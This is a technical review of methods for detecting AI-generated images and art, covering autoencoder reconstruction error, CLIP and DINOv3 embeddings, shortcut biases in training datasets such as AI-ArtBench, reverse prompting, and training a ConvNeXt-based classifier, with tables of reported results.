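Ricker and colleagues replaced the whole diffusion model with its autoencoder alone. Every picture from a latent diffusion model has already come out of the decoder, so another trip through the autoencoder should change it little. A photograph or a painting never had to fit the decoder and should change more. For a given autoencoder, with encoder E and decoder D, the error is:

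error(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

The distance d is LPIPS, which compares the two pictures by the responses they produce inside an image-recognition network and worked better than comparing pixels. AEROBLADE needs no training. It repeats the calculation with several autoencoders, keeps the smallest error, and classifies the picture as synthetic if that error is below a threshold. Adding some of the diffusion model's denoising steps didn't improve the results, and adding many made them worse.

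In the 2024 test, AEROBLADE caught 96% to 99.9% of pictures from each of seven generators while wrongly flagging 5% of real ones. Its success depended heavily on which autoencoder it used. Ricker and colleagues measured this by average precision, which is 1 if every synthetic picture ranks above every real one and about 0.5 for random ranking in this test. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.1, average precision was 0.992 with the matching autoencoder, 0.716 with Stable Diffusion 2's, and 0.543 with Kandinsky 2.1's. Midjourney's autoencoder isn't public, but AEROBLADE detected Midjourney's pictures almost perfectly using the one from Stable Diffusion 2.

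*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) shows how exact the match has to be. Pandey passed each picture through an autoencoder and measured how far its embedding moved, using the middle layers of DINOv3, a large network trained on images without captions, to compute the embedding. The table shows the share of synthetic images caught at a 5% false positive rate, with 200 synthetic images per generator and real photographs shrunk to the same sizes. SD stands for Stable Diffusion, and SDXL 0.9 and 1.0 are two versions of one autoencoder.

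| Generator | SD 1 autoencoder | SD 2 autoencoder | SDXL 0.9 autoencoder | SDXL 1.0 autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 16.0% | 95.0% | 41.0% | 15.5% |
| SDXL | 1.5% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 100.0% |
| Midjourney v5 | 41.5% | 91.0% | 42.5% | 23.5% |
| DALL-E 3 | 22.0% | 32.5% | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| Firefly | 4.0% | 8.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

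The autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 share an encoder and differ only in the decoder, yet swapping them lowers detection from 95% or more to 26% or less. The weights of the two SDXL autoencoders differ only slightly. Pandey found the matching one after the prediction for the other had failed, so the SDXL result is less independent than the rest, but a rise from 7% to 100% is too large to be due to chance.

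This dependence limits what the method can detect. Nobody outside Adobe can check images against Firefly's own decoder unless Adobe publishes it. DALL-E 2 generates pixels without an autoencoder, so it has no decoder to match. For DALL-E 3, the method detected only 34.5% of images even with the decoder that OpenAI released. That decoder adds random noise, which may stop it from reproducing its own pictures. Pandey also couldn't confirm that the DALL-E 3 service used it.

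Better autoencoders may also leave less to measure. Autoencoders lose mainly fine detail. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.94 between an image's autoencoder loss and its high-frequency content, for both SDXL and the newer FLUX.1. FLUX.1's latent code has 16 numbers at each position, compared with 4 in Stable Diffusion. When the two generators replaced part of a picture, FLUX.1 changed the rest of the picture less (1.63 against 2.41 on the paper's measure), and its edits were harder to detect.

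### How reconstruction fails on simple, soft and resized pictures

Ricker and colleagues found that autoencoders reconstruct flat areas accurately in both real and synthetic pictures. The difference in reconstruction error is largest in complicated areas, so synthetic logos and other simple designs are harder to detect. This could be a serious problem for art, because a human-made cartoon with flat colours might have an error as small as that of a synthetic picture. A threshold chosen using photographs should therefore be tested on such work before it is used there.

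Softness causes a similar mistake. In one of Pandey's tests, AEROBLADE flagged 48% of slightly blurred real photographs at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives. Pandey's embedding measure flagged only 5.5%, but it is more likely to miss generated pictures that have been blurred, because blurring moves its scores toward those of real photographs. Pandey also trained a classifier on real photographs and their autoencoder copies, without any pictures from generators. A mild blur lowered its detection rate from 87.9% to 61.1%.

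Resizing has a comparable effect because the resized pixels are no longer the decoder's direct output. Shrinking pictures to three-quarters of their size and saving them as JPEGs lowered the same classifier's score by 22.5 percentage points. Many pictures posted online have been processed this way. On a collection of web images, the best autoencoder Pandey tried detected only 37% of the synthetic ones.

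*Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists heavy computation and dependence on the reconstructing model as the main limits of reconstruction. Using only the autoencoder greatly reduces the computation, but not the dependence. A small reconstruction error under a specific autoencoder is useful evidence if the file is original and the picture is detailed. A large error doesn't show that a person made the picture, because the generator might use a different decoder or none.

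### Embeddings from pretrained networks

CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images so that matching images and captions would have similar embeddings. A researcher can build a detector by freezing CLIP's weights and training only a small classifier on its embeddings. This does not require access to a generator or a theory of the errors generators make.

Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, investigated what a CLIP-based detector responds to. They trained it on photographs and synthetic images generated from descriptions of those photographs, so that both groups had similar subjects. They compared its scores with 168 named qualities, such as sharpness and vignetting, which they measured with CLIP's text embeddings. Clean framing and high clarity correlated with higher synthetic scores, and the look of instant film or documentary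 photography with lower ones. These correlations don't prove that the detector relies on those qualities. A classifier given only the 168 qualities had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.921 for the full embedding, so the list misses part of the evidence.

The link with polish is a concern for art because skilled digital illustrators may aim for a very clean look. Expert artists in the Chicago study were also suspicious of pictures that looked too clean. A detector trained mostly on rough or old human work could learn to treat professional finish as a sign of generation.

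Embeddings don't contain a single sign shared by all generated pictures either. When Willi and colleagues trained one classifier on diffusion pictures and another on GAN pictures, the two learned nearly unrelated rules. The section on newer generators covers the resulting loss of accuracy.

Detection accuracy depends heavily on the choice of pretrained network. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained the simplest kind of classifier on frozen embeddings from several networks, using pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the synthetic examples. On four collections of images from the web, average accuracy was 94.0% with DINOv3 and 63.6% with its predecessor, DINOv2. Zhou and colleagues think the newer networks do better because their web training data includes many synthetic images. Links to two sites for sharing AI models and images became much more common in web archives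 from 2023. But they didn't train otherwise identical networks with and without synthetic images, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

Embedding detectors can miss the trace that reconstruction methods measure. Zhou and colleagues call them "essentially blind" to real images that have only passed through an autoencoder. Pandey also found that detectors trained on synthetic pictures flagged just 15% to 25% of such copies. Missing this trace is sometimes an advantage, because a person may well have made the picture before a program processed it. It also means the two methods can make different mistakes.

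### Human and synthetic paintings in CLIP

The clearest evidence about paintings comes from Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*. Asperti calculated CLIP embeddings for human paintings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington and for synthetic paintings from AI-Pastiche, a collection of 1,474 pictures by 19 generators in historical Western styles. Each embedding has 768 numbers. Asperti then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. A picture's position along a direction v is:

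position = (embedding − average embedding) · v

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The calculation doesn't use the labels "human" and "synthetic", and nobody trained CLIP to tell the two groups of pictures apart, but they largely separated along the first two directions. The same happened with a sample from AI-WikiArt, which combines WikiArt paintings with pictures from three other generators, and with recent generators such as Midjourney 7 and gpt-image-1.5.

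The CLIP model Asperti used is older than Stable Diffusion, so its training data can hardly have included modern diffusion pictures. Synthetic images in the training data, which Zhou and colleagues offer as an explanation, may help, but embeddings can separate human and synthetic paintings without them.

Asperti tested several simple explanations:

- **Colour.** The groups mixed slightly more after conversion to greyscale but stayed mostly apart. Their palettes were also similar.
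- **Fine detail.** The separation largely survived when Asperti shrank the pictures to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarged them again. It weakened at 48 × 48 and was mostly gone at 24 × 24.
- **Small areas, borders and overall composition.** A classifier trained on embeddings of random crops was 51.6% accurate when the crop's side was 10% of the picture's shorter side, 76.3% at 20% and 94.3% at 40%. The signal therefore needs a fairly large area but not the whole composition.
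- **Brightness and contrast.** The synthetic paintings had more local contrast, but such measures were only weakly related to a picture's position along the two directions.

Asperti also claims to have ruled out file format and compression, but the test doesn't support this. Asperti saved each picture again as a PNG and checked that the embedding stayed the same, but PNG is lossless, so any earlier JPEG damage would still be in the pixels. The results on shrunken pictures are better evidence that compression isn't the main cause, since shrinking removes much of that damage.

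Another possible explanation is that the human works are mostly reproductions of physical paintings, while the synthetic ones were digital from the start. Lighting, varnish, canvas and the museum's photography could all contribute to the separation. Comparing the synthetic works with human digital paintings would test this, and the result would matter to illustrators who work only digitally.

### How much texture statistics explain

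Asperti next tried to predict each picture's position from measurements that people can interpret. The first was a map of edge directions across the picture. The second, the scattering transform, applies small wave-shaped filters of several sizes and orientations and averages the strength of each response. It also applies filters to the maps of response strength, to measure how fine texture varies over larger areas. With three sizes and four orientations, the transform produces 61 numbers, made up of the average brightness, 12 responses to single filters and 48 responses to pairs of filters.

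The table shows the best R² values, where R² is the share of the variation in position that the measurements predict.

| Measurements and model | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Edge directions, linear model | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Edge directions, small neural network | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Scattering, linear model | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Scattering, small neural network | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Texture at several scales therefore predicts at most about 60% of the variation along these directions. These figures don't measure how accurately texture distinguishes human from synthetic paintings, because pictures within each group also vary along these directions.

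The synthetic paintings had stronger scattering responses at every scale, especially for combinations of scales. The responses varied across each picture in proportion to their strength, which suggests generally stronger structure rather than one repeated texture. Asperti speculates that training rewards generators for sharp edges and for details that fit the larger forms.

A further experiment suggests that texture explains less than 60% of the separation. Asperti altered synthetic paintings slightly to move their embeddings along the first direction. Alterations guided by the scattering measurements moved the embeddings only about a quarter as far as alterations guided by CLIP itself. If the measurements captured most of what CLIP responds to, the two distances should have been closer. The rest of the separation is still unexplained. Asperti suggests it may involve relationships between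 distant parts of a picture, which CLIP can represent and scattering can't, and doesn't completely rule out hidden watermarks.

The alterations guided by CLIP were almost invisible, with no pixel changing by more than 5% of the brightness range. This is a practical weakness because someone who knows which network a detector uses could shift a picture's embedding without visibly changing the picture. *Chroma Clues* also raises the concern that training generators with CLIP, as some developers already do, may gradually remove the differences that CLIP-based detectors measure.

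### Combining the evidence

Combining methods helps most when they make different mistakes. *FIRE* (2024), an early example, measured reconstruction error in separate frequency bands. Two methods from 2026 add other evidence to embeddings, but both were tested on photographs or general images, not specifically on art.

SlopeGuard adds the slope of the spectrum to a CLIP embedding. On a benchmark of 25 sources, this raised accuracy from 78.8% to 83.7%, and a training rule based on the slope raised it further to 85.1%. The gain may not come from the picture's natural spectrum, because SlopeGuard measures the slope on a new image assembled from small patches of the picture, and the seams between patches affect the spectrum. When Fu and colleagues measured the slope on the original picture instead, accuracy was 78.5%, slightly below the 79.2% of a version that didn't give the slope to the classifier.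 On the DALL-E 3 test, SlopeGuard was only 45.5% accurate, which is worse than guessing.

Pandey combined a reconstruction detector with an embedding detector that other researchers had trained on 162,000 synthetic images. The method puts both scores on the same scale without further training by subtracting each detector's average score on real photographs and dividing by the standard deviation. It then adds the two results. The table shows the share of synthetic images caught at thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate.

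| Collection | Embedding detector alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage (eight older generators) | 85.3% | 91.5% |
| Chameleon (web images) | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| Synthbuster (nine generators) | 80.3% | 91.9% |

On Synthbuster, adding a reconstruction detector to an embedding detector gained nearly 12 percentage points, while adding a second embedding detector gained only about 3, so the gain doesn't come simply from using two detectors. Combining the two types can still make detection worse when one is weak. Detection of pictures from GLIDE, which has no autoencoder, fell from 74.9% to 62.8%.

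A frozen embedding is the best starting point for a detector of AI-generated art, because it works without access to the generator and has the strongest evidence from paintings. Reconstruction error is worth adding for original, detailed files from generators with public autoencoders. Before using the combination, its builder should test it on the human works that the separate measurements seem most likely to misclassify: flat cartoons, soft watercolours and polished digital paintings.

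## Assembling human and synthetic art for training

A detector learns whatever separates its two classes of training pictures, so those classes should differ only in origin. If every human work is a small JPEG and every synthetic one is a large PNG, a classifier can score perfectly without learning anything about generators. Such an accidental difference is called a shortcut. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal it, because test pictures usually come from the same collection and have the same flaw.

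A detector can learn shortcuts unless the human and synthetic images match in subject, style, pixel dimensions, file format and processing history, such as cropping, shrinking and compression. AI-ArtBench, a large public collection of human and synthetic art, matches them in style but in little else.

### An audit of AI-ArtBench

Rammuni Silva and colleagues built AI-ArtBench to train their ArtBrain classifier. It covers ten styles, from Renaissance painting to Surrealism and Japanese ukiyo-e prints.

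| Source | Pictures | Size in pixels | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60,000 | 256 × 256 | Web images, cropped to a square and shrunk |
| Latent Diffusion | 62,092 | 256 × 256 | Generated at this size |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 62,923 | 768 × 768 | Generated at this size |

The human works come from ArtBench-10. Liao, Liu and colleagues (*The ArtBench Dataset*, 2022) collected them from WikiArt and two specialist websites, removed near-duplicates and chose 6,000 per style, favouring artists with fewer works. To make the synthetic pictures, Rammuni Silva and colleagues gave both generators the prompt "A painting in <art style> art style", changing only the name of the style.

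The difference in size is the most obvious possible shortcut. A network that takes 224-pixel input shrinks a Stable Diffusion picture to less than a third of its width but a human work only to seven-eighths, and heavy shrinking changes the fine texture. All five detectors that Thakur and colleagues trained on AI-ArtBench caught Stable Diffusion pictures slightly more often than Latent Diffusion ones. Either a size shortcut or a stronger fingerprint in the Stable Diffusion pictures would have that effect. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors also caught over 91% of the Latent Diffusion pictures, which are the same size as the human works, and later missed 43% to 58% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures that were also 768 pixels square. How much size contributes will remain unknown until someone shrinks the Stable Diffusion pictures in the same way as the human works and retrains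 the detectors.

The prompt names no subject, so the synthetic and human images probably differ in subject. Each generator produced its typical subjects for a style, while the human works show everything their artists chose to depict, and ArtBench-10 even includes some murals and sculptures. Nobody has measured this effect directly, but it makes the Stable Diffusion 3.5 result harder to interpret. Those images had the same subjects as human works, so the detectors may have been unable to rely on differences in subject, in addition to being tested on a new generator.

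Picture frames may be another unintended cue for detectors. In early trials, Stable Diffusion often painted a frame around the picture, so Rammuni Silva and colleagues told it to avoid a "photo frame", but they didn't give Latent Diffusion the same instruction. Thakur and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that influenced one detector. Some of the strongest responses were near frame edges, both in synthetic pictures and in human works that it wrongly flagged. They examined only one extreme example per style for each kind of verdict, so this evidence is only suggestive.

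The human and synthetic images also differ in how their files were made. As in Asperti's comparison, most of the human works are reproductions of physical ones, and Rammuni Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic images look crisper. When they displayed van Gogh's *Starry Night* on a laptop and photographed the screen with a phone, their classifier's prediction changed drastically. Changing the contrast also had a large effect. This is only one painting, but it shows that how someone captures a work can affect the prediction.

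The training split has 105,015 synthetic pictures and 50,000 human ones, which biases a classifier toward labeling uncertain pictures as synthetic. Thakur and colleagues set aside some human works for later testing, then cut every source to 4,000 pictures per style. That still left two synthetic pictures for each human one, so they weighted errors on human works twice as heavily in training. They also created a separate validation split for choosing settings. Rammuni Silva and colleagues had used the test pictures for that purpose, which tends to inflate test scores.

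### Experiments that measured shortcuts

The clearest measurements come from photographs. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) studied GenImage, a benchmark with JPEG photographs and uncompressed synthetic images from eight generators. Five other common collections had the same mismatch in compression.

Researchers trained ResNet-50 detectors on GenImage and then compressed the synthetic test images. At JPEG quality 95, which causes little visible damage, average accuracy was 53.9% because the detectors classified most synthetic images as real. To check whether compression had only destroyed the generators' traces, the researchers also tested real photographs of faces stored without compression. A detector trained on Midjourney images classified 80.5% of them as real, rising to 94.8% after compression at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Real photographs have no generator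 traces to destroy, so the detector must have been treating compression as a sign that an image was real.

Detectors also tended to do worst on real photographs about the same size as their synthetic training images. A detector trained on 128-pixel BigGAN images made most of its mistakes on very small photographs, and one trained on 1,024-pixel Midjourney images did worse on large ones.

To match the classes, Grommelt and colleagues then kept only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side with JPEG quality 96, compressed 512-pixel synthetic images to the same quality, and used equal numbers of both for each subject. Average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, although the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion became about seven percentage points less accurate on Wukong, a generator with the same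 output size, probably because they could no longer use image size as a shortcut.

Compressing training pictures at random qualities is a common remedy, but it only reduces the problem. The photographs are then compressed twice and the synthetic images once, and a detector can learn that difference too. AI-ArtBench may have this flaw, because its synthetic pictures are JPEGs straight from the generator, while websites had probably already compressed the human works.

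### Making a synthetic copy of each real image

Newer methods make a synthetic counterpart from each real image, so they don't need to search for matching pictures. The simplest trains a detector on real images and their autoencoder copies, as Pandey did. Each copy has the same subject, layout and size as its original and can be saved in the same format. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) review several variants in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*. AlignedForensics uses plain autoencoder copies, DDA also reduces differences in pixels and frequencies, DRCT reconstructs the image with a diffusion model, and REM adds controlled noise to the latent code. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) adds copies with only part of the image changed.

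Li and colleagues found that a detector trained on one kind of copy learns mainly the traces left by the process that made those copies. Autoencoder copies worked better for detecting diffusion images, while copies made by degrading real images and restoring them with SRGAN, a GAN designed for enlarging pictures, worked better for detecting GAN images. Training one detector on both kinds didn't reliably combine their strengths, so the team trained two detectors and a small network that sets how much weight each one gets. They blame the single detector's results on conflicting training signals, but the signals they measured were mostly unrelated rather than opposed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015 on a scale from −1 to 1.

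An autoencoder copy still shows what the painter painted, and SRGAN is an AI upscaler, so an art detector trained to call these copies synthetic may also flag human works that someone has enlarged with AI. Those works should count as human-made. A training collection for art therefore also needs fully generated pictures, and some AI-enlarged human works labelled as human.

### Reverse prompting

Reverse prompting matches the subject without reusing any of the human work's pixels. A program writes a caption for a human work, and a generator makes a new picture from the caption. The Chicago study did this with ten works per style. Thakur and colleagues did it with 10,000 works, in four steps:

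1. They set aside 1,000 human works in each of the ten styles and kept them out of training.
2. A program called CLIP Interrogator wrote a prompt for each work. It combines a caption of the visible content with the style, artist and other tags whose CLIP embeddings are closest to the picture's. For one Baroque painting, it described a family with a bird and added tags such as "Jacob Jordaens" and "oil on canvas".
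3. They added the style and the painting's title to the prompt.
4. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated a picture, with a random seed derived from the original's filename.

At the reported speeds, captioning 10,000 works takes about two hours on one high-end graphics processor, and generating the pictures takes about nine.

Thakur and colleagues then measured how well half of the new pictures matched their prompts, using the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings. In nine of the ten styles, the average was between 0.26 and 0.29 for the correct prompt and between 0.09 and 0.13 for a random prompt from the same style. For ukiyo-e, the two values were much closer, at 0.31 and 0.23. A high score for ukiyo-e partly reflects what all pictures in that style share, so it is weaker evidence that a picture shows the subject in its prompt.

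Matching subjects leaves other differences, such as size. The new pictures were 768 pixels square, while the human works were still 256. A better procedure would start from the original-size files, which Liao and colleagues also provide, and crop, shrink and compress both classes in the same way. It would also turn off any watermark the generator adds. Grommelt and colleagues warn that Stable Diffusion can add one, and a detector that learns the watermark will fail on generators without it.

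### AI-WikiArt and AI-Pastiche

Two other collections of synthetic paintings have complementary strengths. AI-WikiArt comes from Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, and AI-Pastiche from Asperti, George and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles*.

| | AI-WikiArt | AI-Pastiche |
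|---|---|---|
| Human works | 39,530, by 128 artists | None |
| Synthetic pictures | About 118,600, at one per generator for each human work | 1,474 (953 in the first version) |
| Generators | 3 | 19 (12 in the first version) |
| Styles | 27 | Western painting styles of the past five centuries |
| Prompts | One for each human work | 73, written with ChatGPT's help |

AI-WikiArt uses reverse prompting. GPT-4.1-mini captioned each painting, and the prompt was for a picture that closely resembles the named artist's work without copying it exactly. This matches subjects and styles well, but a detector trained on the result learns from the synthetic images of only three generators: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and F-Lite.

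Two of those generators, FLUX and F-Lite, may also be too easy to recognise. Fu and colleagues asked six vision-language models, which answer questions about images, whether each synthetic picture was a real painting by the artist it imitated. Three of them rejected almost all the FLUX and F-Lite pictures, while the Stable Diffusion pictures fooled the models more often. One of the three also rejected most genuine paintings, so its answers are weak evidence, but the other two models' answers support the concern.

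AI-Pastiche covers far more generators but is too small to train a detector on its own. For the first version, Asperti and colleagues generated more than 20 pictures per prompt and kept the best, discarding over a third. This selection makes the dataset a realistic test for a seller's hand-picked work, but not for typical output. The generators' default sizes also range from 512 to 2,048 pixels, so a classifier meant to name the generator could use image size as a shortcut.

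A sensible approach is to train on AI-WikiArt and test on AI-Pastiche plus human paintings from a third source. Asperti mostly used this split when studying CLIP embeddings. Neither collection is designed for contemporary digital illustration, so a detector for that kind of art needs additional pictures.

### Unreliable labels and artists' consent

Human art collected after 2022 may include undeclared synthetic pictures. ArtBench-10 largely avoids this problem because it came out in June 2022, before Stable Diffusion became public. More recent collections often depend on what people say about their own posts. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* tests on two collections whose makers used tags to find synthetic images on Reddit, Facebook and X. A tag is reasonable evidence that a picture is synthetic, but untagged pictures may be synthetic too.

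Wrong labels distort both training and testing. If 5% of the works labelled human are synthetic, a perfect detector will appear to have a false positive rate of 5%. If its builder raises the threshold to bring that figure down to 1%, the detector will miss more synthetic works.

Vision-language models are unreliable for cleaning up the labels. None of the six that Fu and colleagues tested classified the *Mona Lisa* as authentic. Safer sources of human art are files reliably dated before mid-2022 and recent work that artists supply with sketches or layered files. Works that mix human and synthetic art need their own labels so that a builder can include or exclude them.

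Asking artists directly also lets researchers get their consent. Liao and colleagues state that only they took part in collecting ArtBench-10, so they consulted no artists. The collection contains copyrighted works under what they call a "Fair Use license", but fair use is an exception in US copyright law and doesn't mean that an artist has agreed. The metadata marks which works are in the public domain. Using only those avoids most of the copyright problem but leaves out most living artists, whom false accusations harm most.

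Thakur and colleagues describe reverse prompting (captioning an artist's work and generating a similar picture from the caption) as a way to imitate that artist without permission. A builder who uses it on living artists' work should get the artists' agreement and avoid publishing prompts that name them.

### Checks that expose a shortcut

The easiest check is to train a classifier on file properties alone, such as width, height, size in bytes, format, JPEG quality and the presence of metadata. If the human and synthetic files match in these properties, its balanced accuracy on new files should be close to 50%. AI-ArtBench fails this check on width alone. In its test split, labeling every 768-pixel-wide picture as synthetic catches 10,000 of the 20,000 synthetic pictures and flags none of the 10,000 human works, for a balanced accuracy of 75%.

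Other restricted classifiers can test for other shortcuts. If the subjects match, a classifier given only the captions should also do no better than chance. Another, given only a narrow strip along each edge, can show whether frames or borders distinguish human from synthetic art.

The finished detector needs tests that change one image property at a time. The builder can compress human works that were stored uncompressed, as Grommelt and colleagues did with photographs, and check whether the detector's scores change. Plotting the false positive rate against image size can reveal whether the detector relies on size to classify images.

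It also helps to report results separately for each source of human work. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports separate results for real images with and without compression, since a mismatch in compression can significantly alter a detector's results. For art, one of the sources should be a museum or a group of artists whose files were not used in training. If a detector rarely flags human works from its training sources but often flags those from the new source, it has probably learned how the training works were digitised.

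## Training a convolutional network to recognise synthetic art

Most builders of art detectors start with a network that can already classify photographs and adapt it to separate human from synthetic art. The adapted network can be nearly perfect on pictures from generators it was trained on. ArtBrain's network, AttentionConvNeXt, correctly identified the source of 99.97% of its test pictures. But a much smaller network without its special design did equally well, and the test covered only two generators.

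### Preparing the pictures

Researchers normally make every picture the same size so that the program can process many at once. Thakur and colleagues resized theirs to 224 × 224 pixels. Bianco, Castellano and colleagues used the same size in *Identifying AI-Generated Art with Deep Learning*, but cropped each picture to its centre.

Shrinking pictures can make a detector less accurate. In *AnimeDL-2M*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built two versions of AniXplore, a detector for AI-generated anime. One shrank pictures to 512 × 512 pixels. The other padded them to 1,024 × 1,024 without shrinking them further, since their longer side was already 1,024 pixels. When both were trained only on Stable Diffusion pictures, the 1,024-pixel version caught 75.9% of SDXL pictures and the 512-pixel version caught 65.6%. The 1,024-pixel version also wrongly flagged fewer human drawings, 0.8% compared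 with 4.7%. However, both caught about 56% of FLUX pictures.

The program then rescales the colour values to the range used in the network's earlier training. Thakur and colleagues divide each value by 255, subtract the average for that colour in ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and divide by the standard deviation. For red, the average is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so a red value of 200 becomes (200/255 − 0.485) / 0.229 = 1.31.

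### Reusing a network trained on photographs

A network trained on ImageNet has learned filters for edges, textures and shapes, and many of these are useful on paintings. Rammuni Silva and colleagues measured the benefit of starting from ImageNet weights with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows design ideas from transformers. Their task had 30 classes, one for each combination of ten styles and three sources: human artists, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion. Starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones raised ConvNeXt's accuracy from 77.2% to 84.5%.

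The builder must also decide which layers to freeze, meaning which weights to leave unchanged during training. Thakur and colleagues froze the whole pretrained network and trained only a final layer. With ConvNeXt-Base, which has 88.6 million weights, that leaves 1,024 weights and one constant to train. Training is fast because the program computes each picture's embedding once and stores it. So few adjustable numbers also can't easily be fitted to the quirks of individual training pictures. However, filters learned from photographs may miss faint traces of a generator.

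AttentionConvNeXt keeps its early and middle layers frozen and trains its later layers further, starting from ImageNet weights. On the same 30,000 AI-ArtBench test pictures, it identified the source with 99.97% accuracy, while Thakur and colleagues' fully frozen ConvNeXt had a balanced accuracy of 97.3%. Training the later layers probably explains much of the difference, but AttentionConvNeXt also had more training pictures and a larger classifier. Freezing every layer reduces accuracy less when the network is stronger, as with a frozen CLIP network that reached 99.7%.

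### The final classifier and the loss

For a choice between human and synthetic, the last layer produces one total, z, and converts it into a score p between 0 and 1. For 30 classes, it produces 30 totals and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

Training needs a measure of how wrong each answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For two classes, the loss on one picture is:

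loss = −c × [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a synthetic picture and 0 for a human one, and c is a weight for the picture's class. If c is 1, a synthetic picture with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. A confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant correct answer. With 30 classes, the loss is the negative log of the probability the network gives the correct class.

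Thakur and colleagues weighted errors on human works twice as heavily as errors on synthetic ones. They set each class's weight, c, to the total number of pictures divided by twice the number in that class, which gives 105,000 / 70,000 = 1.5 for human works and 105,000 / 140,000 = 0.75 for synthetic ones.

The program then adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version of training, the change to the weight on embedding number x is:

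change = −learning rate × c × (p − y) × x

Suppose the network gives a human work a score of 0.9, and x is 2. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weight changes by −0.001 × 1.5 × 0.9 × 2 = −0.0027, which slightly lowers the score the network will give similar pictures. Thakur and colleagues used AdamW, a refinement of this method that adapts the step size for each weight. An epoch is one pass through all the training pictures.

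### Separate validation and test sets

A network can keep improving on its training pictures after it has stopped improving on new ones, so the builder needs a validation set for choosing when to stop. The builder also needs a test set that isn't used to make any choices. Thakur and colleagues used 105,000 pictures for training, 15,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. They trained for ten epochs and kept the weights with the highest balanced accuracy on the validation set. They then tried 99 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 on the validation set and chose the best for each network.

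They used the test set only after choosing the epoch and threshold on the validation set. The frozen ConvNeXt scored 97.45% on the validation pictures and 97.27% on the test pictures. None of the five networks scored more than 0.35 percentage points lower on the test set than on the validation set, so choosing the epoch and threshold had inflated the validation scores very little. ConvNeXt was still improving slightly at the tenth epoch, so longer training might have raised its score.

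### How AttentionConvNeXt combines features

Ordinary ConvNeXt classifies a picture using the feature maps (grids of filter responses) from its last layer. AttentionConvNeXt, which Rammuni Silva and colleagues published in December 2024, also uses maps from earlier layers. Low-level maps record features such as edges and fine texture, middle-level maps combinations of these, and high-level maps larger forms. AttentionConvNeXt stacks all three sets into one block, in which each map is called a channel.

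This design gives the classifier direct access to fine texture that later layers might discard, which should help with detection because generators often leave fine-grained traces. But it also gives the classifier many channels that are irrelevant to a particular picture. AttentionConvNeXt reduces their influence with squeeze-and-excitation, a method that calculates a weight for every channel in three steps:

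1. **Squeeze.** Average each channel over all its positions, which gives a list of averages, Y.
2. **Excitation.** Calculate the channel weights, ω = sigmoid(W₂ × ReLU(W₁ × Y)).
3. **Scaling.** Multiply every value in a channel by that channel's weight.

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights that the network learns in training. W₁ shortens the list of averages, and W₂ expands it back to its original length. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The sigmoid, the same formula that turns z into a score, keeps each channel weight between 0 and 1.

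Suppose two channels have four positions each. Channel A holds 4, 2, 2 and 0 (average 2), and channel B holds 1, 0, 0 and 3 (average 1). Let W₁ be (1, −1) and W₂ be (2, −2).

- W₁ × Y = 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1, and ReLU leaves it at 1.
- W₂ × 1 = (2, −2), and the sigmoid turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12.
- Channel A becomes 3.52, 1.76, 1.76 and 0. Channel B becomes 0.12, 0, 0 and 0.36.

The weights depend on the picture. If the averages were 1 and 2 instead, W₁ × Y would be −1, ReLU would change it to 0, and both channels would get a weight of 0.5. Each weight applies to a whole channel, so this kind of attention selects types of feature, not areas of the picture.

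A two-layer classifier then converts the weighted channels into 30 probabilities. During training, dropout sets a random selection of values to zero at each step to make the classifier less likely to memorise its training data.

### Results for source and style

AttentionConvNeXt was 86.9% accurate on the 30 combinations of source and style. The table shows its F1 score for each combination. F1 combines the share of a class's pictures that the network identified correctly with the share of pictures it assigned to that class that belonged there.

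| Style | Human | Latent Diffusion | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art Nouveau | 0.704 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Baroque | 0.785 | 0.957 | 0.994 |
| Expressionism | 0.588 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| Impressionism | 0.523 | 0.763 | 0.994 |
| Post-Impressionism | 0.576 | 0.755 | 0.994 |
| Realism | 0.499 | 0.910 | 1.000 |
| Renaissance | 0.811 | 0.954 | 0.994 |
| Romanticism | 0.605 | 0.919 | 0.999 |
| Surrealism | 0.825 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
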